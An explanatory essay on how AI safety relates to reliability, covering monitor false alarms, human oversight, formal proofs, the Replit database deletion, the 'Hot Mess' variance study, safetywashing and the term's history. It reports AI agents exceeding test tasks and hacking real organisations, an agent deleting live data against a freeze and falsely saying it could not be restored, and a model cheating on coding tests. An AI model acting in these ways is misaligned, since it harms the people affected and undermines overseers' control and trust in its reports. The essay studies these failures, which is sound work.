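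AISI has had to apply several of these measures to its own work. During a 2026 test of hacking ability, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter limits may make the tests less realistic.

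In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models, the most capable ones, were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the same month that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations.

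### How oversight can make a system less reliable

Any check that can stop harmful actions can also stop harmless ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and an automatic monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions but also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless actions, so only about 1 in 106 of its flags is correct.

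If every flag halts the agent, a harmless task of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of being stopped by a false alarm (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). If a person instead spends a minute reviewing each flag, the flags from the million actions take about 168 hours to review, which is more than four working weeks.

A more selective monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful actions. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless actions, the same task would have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. But it might then catch only 70 harmful actions instead of 95. The chain would have to decide how many delayed orders it would accept to prevent one serious error, and the answer should be different for refunds and for medicines.

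In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its own AI models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). BNN Bloomberg reports that the models must also never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure.

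Suppose an agent has to place a medicine order by five o'clock. The approval system is down, but the agent has found a colleague's password that would get the order through. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should not use the password and should report that it couldn't place the order. The delivery then comes a day late, and a patient may have to wait for it. Measured by finished tasks, this agent is less reliable than one that used the password.

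Counting a task as failed when an agent breaks a rule to finish it would remove one incentive for reward hacking, provided that the scorer detects the breach. Suppose one agent finishes 97 out of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in four of them, while another stops at those four rather than break a rule and finishes 93. An ordinary benchmark gives them 97 and 93. If breaches count as failures, both score 93, so the first agent gains nothing from its shortcuts.

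Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models describes what the company wants, and there is no evidence yet that training on it works. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Suleyman said the company would train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment. Written rules change models' behaviour, but not completely. Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on some coding problems after being instructed not to.

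### Can people do the watching?

A serious objection to human oversight is that people are bad at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over a difficult problem from the machine.

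A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her argument. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The operator in the driver's seat was there to take over if the car made a mistake, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators and to address their complacency about the automation.

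A more accurate machine can make its human reviewers less careful. Suppose an assistant suggests a dose for each of 50 questions a day, a pharmacist approves or rejects each suggestion, and 99.5 percent of them are right. The assistant will make a mistake about once every four days. A pharmacist who approves everything without reading it will be right 199 times out of 200 and will seem very efficient. Reviewers also learn to click "approve" without reading when a system is usually wrong, as when nearly all its alarms are false.

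The objection is strong against any plan that depends on a person watching a screen, but much weaker against limited permissions and good records, which don't depend on anybody's attention. Its strength also depends on what the person has to do. Assistant B passes its dose questions to the pharmacist without suggesting an answer, so the pharmacist has to work each one out and can't slip into approving suggestions without checking them. This takes longer, but it keeps the pharmacist in practice.

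Employers can also measure attention. Airport scanners sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. A pharmacy could similarly mix known wrong doses into the suggestions its pharmacists check, and remove them before they reached a customer. A pharmacist who caught 18 out of 20 would have an estimated detection rate of 90 percent. An estimate from 20 trials is rough, but it is better than assuming that someone is paying attention because they are present.

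Using another AI model to do all the monitoring avoids boredom, but both models may miss the same problems, and someone still has to decide how to respond to an alarm. A sensible approach is to have software check everything and people make the few decisions that need judgement. This works only if the software raises few enough alarms for people to take each one seriously.

### Proof as an alternative to watching

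Mathematicians and engineers can support the claim that some programs cannot fail in certain ways. They use formal verification, which means writing a specification of exactly what the program must do and proving that the program does it for every input the specification covers.

Suppose a small program receives a suggested daily dose of paracetamol, x, in milligrams, and returns the smaller of x and the limit of 4,000. If x is 4,000 or less, the program returns x. If x is more than 4,000, it returns 4,000. Those two cases cover every possible number, so the program can never return more than 4,000. No amount of testing could establish that, because there are infinitely many numbers to try.

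The proof doesn't show that 4,000 milligrams is the right limit. That amount is a usual daily maximum for a healthy adult but would be dangerous for a toddler. If the specification leaves out the patient's age, the program can meet it and still allow an overdose.

Proofs about real software used to take years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs first. A separate program can check every step of a proof, so people can accept the results without trusting Claude. They still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they care about.

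Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a proof about a library for RISC-V computer chips. The proof shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they do one thing at a time. This is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to break into software. But the proof wouldn't rule out a program that runs without crashing and produces the wrong result.

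Extending such proofs to a large language model's advice is much harder. An engineer can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of a helpful answer or a misleading omission. Unlike a program's instructions, the billions of values inside a model don't divide into steps with known purposes. Language models are neural networks, and researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that tiny changes to a picture won't change how the network labels it. Those proofs fall far short of showing that an assistant will always warn a customer about warfarin.

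Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could prove that the pharmacy's payment program never issues a refund above £100, whatever the agent requests. They wouldn't need to know the agent's goal, and the guarantee would hold even if the agent recognised every test. The guarantee would still depend on the chain installing the program correctly and leaving the agent no other way to make payments. A proof about the software alone would not have covered the mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

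## Why errors and wrong goals are hard to tell apart

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, and the public evidence fits at least three explanations. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing an agent from the company Replit that builds software from instructions in plain English. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles after nine days of work. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

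Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked because its database queries came back empty. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as taking an empty result to mean that the database held nothing worth keeping. Its training objective may have been badly chosen, rewarding working software so heavily that the agent gave little weight to an order to stop. Or the problem may be missing safeguards, because an agent under a freeze shouldn't have been able to delete live data.

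Engineers could return the agent to the moment before the deletion and run it again many times to test whether the cause was a mistake or a bad objective. The blog post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes general tests for AI failures that would work here. The engineers would repeat the freeze order just before the agent acts. If the agent then left the data alone, the original order had probably lost its influence after days of later text. They would also give the agent an easy way to check what the database contained. If it checked and stopped, it had lacked information. If it deleted the data despite both changes, the engineers would have reason to suspect the priorities it learned in training. Finding training exercises that rewarded agents for ignoring an order to stop would be even stronger evidence of a bad objective.

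Outsiders can't run these tests. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised an investigation into what happened.

The agent's own account is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation, and "I panicked" is what a person might write. The agent's false statement about recovery looks more sinister, and SaaStr calls it an attempt at concealment. But SaaStr also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have hallucinated the statement.

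The evidence for missing safeguards is much better. SaaStr's test and live versions shared one database, and the agent could write to it. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating the two versions. In Replit's current documentation, *Development and production* describes agent sessions that connect to the development database. The shared database explains why the damage was possible, but not why the agent ignored the freeze, so it is compatible with either of the other explanations. Separating the versions protects live data whichever of those is right.

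### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Rerunning an agent has become a standard way to study its failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs by 11 model families and finds that successful runs of a task tend to use tools in a similar way. Agents varied most in how closely they followed this pattern on tasks they sometimes completed and sometimes failed, which suggests unreliability. They varied less on tasks they always failed, because they kept using tools in the same wrong way, which suggests a lack of ability.

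Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this kind of comparison into a measurement. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right dose of a syrup is 10 millilitres, and a model is asked for the dose four times. Bias is the gap between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their average. Error is the average squared distance of its answers from the right one.

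| Four answers (ml) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 11, 11, 13, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the researchers used a related formula for them, based on the probabilities a model gives to each option.

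They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, generally running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

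In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

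As Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

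Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the model in the second row of the table gave independent answers, averaging four at a time would cut its variance from 4 to 1, while the model in the first row would still answer 12. Averaging doesn't help much with agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

### What the measurement can't separate

RobertM, a blogger, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure describes the mix of errors, not how many there are. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it would hit its target nearly every time. A broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also disputed the emphasis on model size, because larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in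 most experiments.

In a reply to the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the team revised its wording. The researcher still defended the main argument, which is that a system steadily pursuing an unwanted goal would show bias. On this argument, errors that are mostly variance are preferable, unless developers trained the system on a bad goal. The researcher also said that the comparison by size depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that the result about length is far more robust.

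*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra variance in that result might then come from the questions rather than the models. The link between length and variance is well supported, but its cause is less certain.

RobertM's most useful objection here is that bias can come from a lack of ability. A model that answers 12 every time may have learned the wrong dose, or it may have learned the right one and still give 12 because customers rate larger doses more highly. Either model belongs in the first row of the table, with the same figures. Replaying the Replit incident wouldn't separate the two causes either. An agent that deleted the data in 95 runs out of 100 might be deliberately disregarding the freeze, or it might be mistaking the live database for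 a test copy every time.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun is an example of the first, because the score it was trained on was correct. The pharmacy's assistant C, which learned from star ratings to leave out warnings, is an example of the second. If the training objective rewards 12 millilitres when the right dose is 10, a perfect learner has no variance and no gap from its objective, but still has a squared error of 4.

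The researchers believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch of this second kind, so their results provide little evidence about how often it occurs. They expect it to account for most of the error where objectives are poor, because greater ability reduces the other parts of the error but not this one. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

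If greater ability removes some errors and not others, a test of "safety" may measure only ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, checked whether the main safety benchmarks of the time had this problem.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis combined these into one ability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

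ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the last two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is 0.9. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
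| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
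| WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with ability, so a developer could raise those scores just by building a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Where the correlation was negative, the danger is the opposite, since more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

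Even two measures with the same name can differ. The researchers measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it mostly reproduces the accuracy ranking.

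A property can correlate highly with general ability and still matter. If a better model gives fewer wrong doses, patients are safer. But Ren and colleagues argue that problems that disappear as models grow need less special research effort than problems that remain or get worse. They would reserve the term "AI safety research" for goals that can be measured separately from general ability. Their "around half" also depends on which tests they counted. The list includes QuALITY and GPQA (a set of hard science questions) because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI, and capable models unsurprisingly do well on both.

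The exact correlations describe only models from 2024 or earlier. The later MASK and Princeton studies used different methods but fit the general pattern, since honesty and reliability didn't improve as much as accuracy.

### Three ways to arrange safety and reliability

Researchers also disagree about whether an ordinary malfunction is a safety problem. Some count reliability as part of safety. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, summarises an international expert report that uses the heading "malfunctions" for both a product failing in the wrong environment and people losing control of autonomous AI. Others, including Rabanser and colleagues, count safety as part of reliability. Leveson and NIST treat the two as separate.

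Whether to separate safety from reliability depends on the purpose. A government listing everything that could hurt people has reason to include malfunctions. A company deciding whether to install an agent may want one assessment that covers how often it fails and how badly. An accident investigator needs to separate them, because a system can cause harm while every part works as intended.

How broadly a report defines safety can change how it classifies the Replit deletion. Under the broad view, the deletion is a safety incident even though nobody was physically hurt and Lemkin recovered the data. An engineer who reserves "safety" for serious harm might record it as a reliability failure and a near miss. Replit couldn't decide from either label whether to retrain the agent or restrict its access.

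### Is safety in the model or in its use?

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in a particular setting, from "upstream" safety, which concerns a model before anyone has chosen a setting for it. Downstream questions include how a self-driving car behaves on wet roads, and upstream questions include whether a language model can evade human control.

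Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions make no sense without the context in which a model is used. Their example is phishing, where a fraudster's email persuades somebody to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones, so they recommend defences elsewhere, such as filters that scan incoming mail. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and reward hacking.

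*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a car in which AI controls the cruising speed, while a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the simple system intervenes, and the passengers get a jerky or interrupted journey but don't crash. This turns a safety problem into a reliability problem, which is easier to manage because it requires less proof.

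When the older control system has to provide the safety itself, Winther and Fredriksen set three conditions. A monitor must detect trouble and hand over control in time, the older system must be able to keep the machine safe once it takes over, and neither the AI nor the monitor may be able to make the older system fail. The last condition is reasonable for cruise control, but it is much harder to guarantee for an agent that can write code and use passwords on the computers that run its safeguards.

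An engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, gives an extreme example of safe use, in which the software can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model is, it can do little with those two answers. But people want agents because they can do far more than label pictures, and every extra permission makes the model's own tendencies matter more.

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either is a mistake. One reason to work on the model is that it brings its abilities and tendencies into every system that uses it. Suppose 1,000 businesses build agents on a model that tends to ignore orders to stop. If 990 restrict its access properly, the other 10 remain exposed. Correcting the model would protect all 1,000,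 including those that didn't know they had a problem.

Waiting until someone has a use for a model can also be too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to policies that treat powerful AI like an ordinary product. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports that concern, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, not while a customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test is a setting too, and that better isolation would have prevented the break-in. Both points are sound. The isolation failed, and the agents were able and inclined to exploit the failure.

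A practical test is to imagine the same model in another system. If the danger disappears, as it would for a Replit agent with no access to live data, the first fix should be to the system. If the danger reappears wherever the model has similar tools, the model needs work too.

### Experts who picture different machines

People's answers may also depend on what they think AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their opinions tended to cluster into two views. In one, AI is a controllable tool that won't have goals of its own and that people can switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry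 about catastrophe.

These patterns in the answers do not show how many respondents belong to each of two camps. Thirty-seven percent of respondents agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Forty-three percent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, while 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both of these questions, at least 20 percent agreed with the last two statements.

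Respondents who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Only 21 percent had a good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Reading a short passage about AI risk during the survey did not clearly change respondents' minds.

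About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship that funded the study. The survey is therefore better evidence that these opinions tend to occur together than of how common they are. It still helps explain why two experts could read the same account of the Replit deletion and disagree. One might see a tool that lacked a basic safeguard, and the other an early example of a machine disregarding an order.

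### Is every safety failure a broken specification?

Some safety failures are hard to describe as failures to meet a specification, which makes it hard to treat safety as a kind of reliability. The Replit incident was partly such a failure, since Lemkin told the agent to change nothing and it deleted his data. But the deletion reached live records because of the shared database, which worked as Replit had designed it. The phishing email is even harder to describe this way, since the model may do exactly what its user asked.

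A defender of the claim can answer that the real specification always included "don't destroy live data" and "don't help fraudsters", even if nobody wrote them down. But this makes "specification" mean everything people want, so the claim becomes true by definition and of little use to an engineer, who needs something definite to test against. People also want incompatible things, so the unwritten specification may contradict itself.

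A comment on the blog post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* offers a counterexample in which a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard. If the standard were removed and the rod stayed the same, the car would be just as safe, but people would lose a reason to trust the rod.

After an accident, engineers can usually write a requirement that would have prevented it, and then test for it. Replit, for example, now requires its agent to work on a separate database, which SaaStr had assumed was already the case.

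## How "AI safety" came to name so many concerns

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary malfunction is a safety problem partly because different groups adopted the term "AI safety" for different purposes. It spread from writers who feared machines more capable than people to researchers who studied accidents, then to companies writing rules for chatbots and to governments worried about many different risks. No one had the authority to drop the old meanings as people added new ones, so all of them are still in use.

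### Superintelligence, then accidents

The fear of highly capable machines is older than the term "AI safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about how to build a "friendly" AI, and he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence*, named for a hypothetical machine far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

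To these writers, safety meant that a superintelligent machine would not destroy or permanently overpower humanity. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes MIRI's reasoning that if a system's assigned goals leave out part of what people want, its incentives will probably conflict catastrophically with theirs. This danger has little to do with wrong answers, and comes partly from how much the system gets right.

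In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) writes that for most of the previous decade, only a small group with this concern had used the term. People who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields.

Some machine-learning researchers wanted a version of the subject that they could experiment on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" resulting from poor design. The team came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment followed two years later. They thought that talk of superintelligence tended to become needlessly speculative, so they illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

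- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
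- **Distributional shift:** the robot takes its office habits to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

In the first two cases, the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. In the last, the objective may be good, but the robot fails because its surroundings have changed, which is close to what engineers call unreliability. By 2016, an influential paper had therefore put wrong goals and ordinary malfunctions under one heading. It also left out much of what people now call safety, including privacy, security and fairness. Amodei and colleagues supported work on these problems but treated accidents as separate.

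Later researchers found this scope too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that the original definitions didn't adequately cover. Researchers worried about extinction, meanwhile, needed their own label. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger called their subject "existential safety" and said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of extinction from AI at length.

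### Rules for chatbots

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies quickly applied the word "safety" to limits on what a chatbot may say. These limits covered both instructions for making a nerve agent and jokes about ethnic groups. Social networks already had "trust and safety" departments, which remove abuse, fraud and illegal material that users post. A chatbot writes its own material, so its developer has to decide in advance what it may say.

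Albergotti reported that by March 2024 the term "AI safety" covered even decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should depict. Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and AI safety advocates worried that such incidents would discredit the rest of their work.

"AI safety" also came to include accuracy. In May 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a public page of safety test results. The tests covered hallucination as well as harmful content, tricks for getting past safeguards, and whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. People who think a safe AI is one that gives right answers can therefore cite this page in support.

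MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, renamed its AI Safety working group "AI Risk and Reliability". The benchmark the group released in December 2024 tests whether chatbots give dangerous or otherwise unacceptable responses in 12 categories, including violent crime, hate and weapons. Leveson would class most of these as safety problems, but the new name replaces the vague term "safety" with "reliability", which engineers use for something else.

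### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Ada Lovelace Institute had urged the government to define safety broadly, listing harms that included accidents, misuse, damage to democratic institutions and poor conditions for workers who help build AI systems. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that a discussion paper for the summit sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, including bias and disruption to jobs.

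In a speech at the time of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to the emphasis on extinction. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" The philosopher John Tasioulas made the opposite complaint, writing that the summit's declaration stretched safety to include human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

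Britain and the United States both founded AI Safety Institutes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the British institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. The American institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti.

Fearnley and Habli quote the British institute's description of the properties it considered relevant to safety, which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. That doesn't quite fit the account of Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She told Albergotti that the British had tried to narrow safety to technical issues in future advanced systems.

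### Working together without a definition

People with such different concerns could still attend the same summit and support the same policies. Wang explains this by calling AI safety a boundary object, something that lets groups cooperate from a loose common understanding without agreeing on a precise definition. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of a natural history museum in California. Trappers, amateur collectors and professional zoologists all handled the museum's animal specimens. A trapper might want payment and a zoologist evidence about habitats, but they needed to agree only on how to preserve and label each animal.

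Wang's main example compares two American policy documents that use the word "safe". The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights blueprint has a principle called "Safe and Effective Systems". It calls for limits on data use, independent audits, and protection from harms such as discrimination, mostly during a system's normal use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, addressed certain powerful models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, for instance if a terrorist used them.

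Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and consistently marks women down. The program violates the blueprint's principle, but it causes no deaths and would not have concerned the sponsors of SB 1047. Another model might treat all applicants fairly and protect their data, but also be able to guide somebody through making a biological weapon. An auditor who checked only for the harms the blueprint emphasises might pass it. Wang concludes that a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill later that September.

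A loose term makes agreement easier. Wang points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety seemed to cover civil rights, job losses, biological weapons and foreign companies training models. A union and a biosecurity expert could both find something in it to support.

But the same looseness can hide a disagreement that people ought to have. In Wang's view, American limits on selling advanced chips to China are mostly about competition, but officials can present them as a safety measure because they restrict who can build powerful AI. If the limits worsen an arms race, they may increase the danger of catastrophe, and few people will notice that conflict while limiting chip sales and preventing catastrophe are both called safety. Wang bases this argument on a handful of documents, with no interviews to show what their drafters intended. The argument still explains well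 why the term stayed in use despite so much disagreement, and it suggests that the term would stop working when somebody has to use it to pass or fail a particular model.

### Two governments drop the word

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a ministerial statement ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the work the team had always done. The institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave questions of bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched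 what the public expected of such a body.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise to study bias and misinformation. The staff may have focused on security from the start, but the institute's stated scope did shrink.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that experts were concerned by what they saw as the institute's turn away from safety and towards national security. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the industry, objected to the UK institute's closer ties with the military. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that using the most advanced AI for defence itself creates security risks, because the systems are vulnerable to cyberattack.

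On 3 June 2025 the United States announced, with a more combative explanation, that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

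The two governments kept much the same list of weapons and crimes, but they treated loss of control differently. Kyle's statement cites a warning that danger may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and says that Britain must not ignore it. Lutnick's statement doesn't mention this possibility, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that people hope to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it.

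*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American centre's director left in July. By November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) was reporting that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a third name for the same body.

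That name reflects President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Trump argued in September that "artificial" didn't describe the technology accurately. Officials have adopted the abbreviation "SI". Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026) describes a press briefing during a nationwide halt to flights, at which a reporter asked whether AI might be to blame. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." If officials use "superintelligence" for every chatbot, people who fear a machine far beyond human ability will need another word for it.

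### Safety and security

The British renaming relied on a distinction engineers had drawn long before AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack, and illustrates the difference with a message sent over an unreliable line.

Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 250 and adds a checksum, here the sum of the digits, which is 7. If noise on the line changes the number to 280, Bob adds up the digits, gets 10 and knows that something went wrong. The checksum protects against accidents like this, but not against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes 250 to 950 and replaces the 7 with a 14. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a key only she and Bob know, so that Eve can't work out the right code for the altered number.

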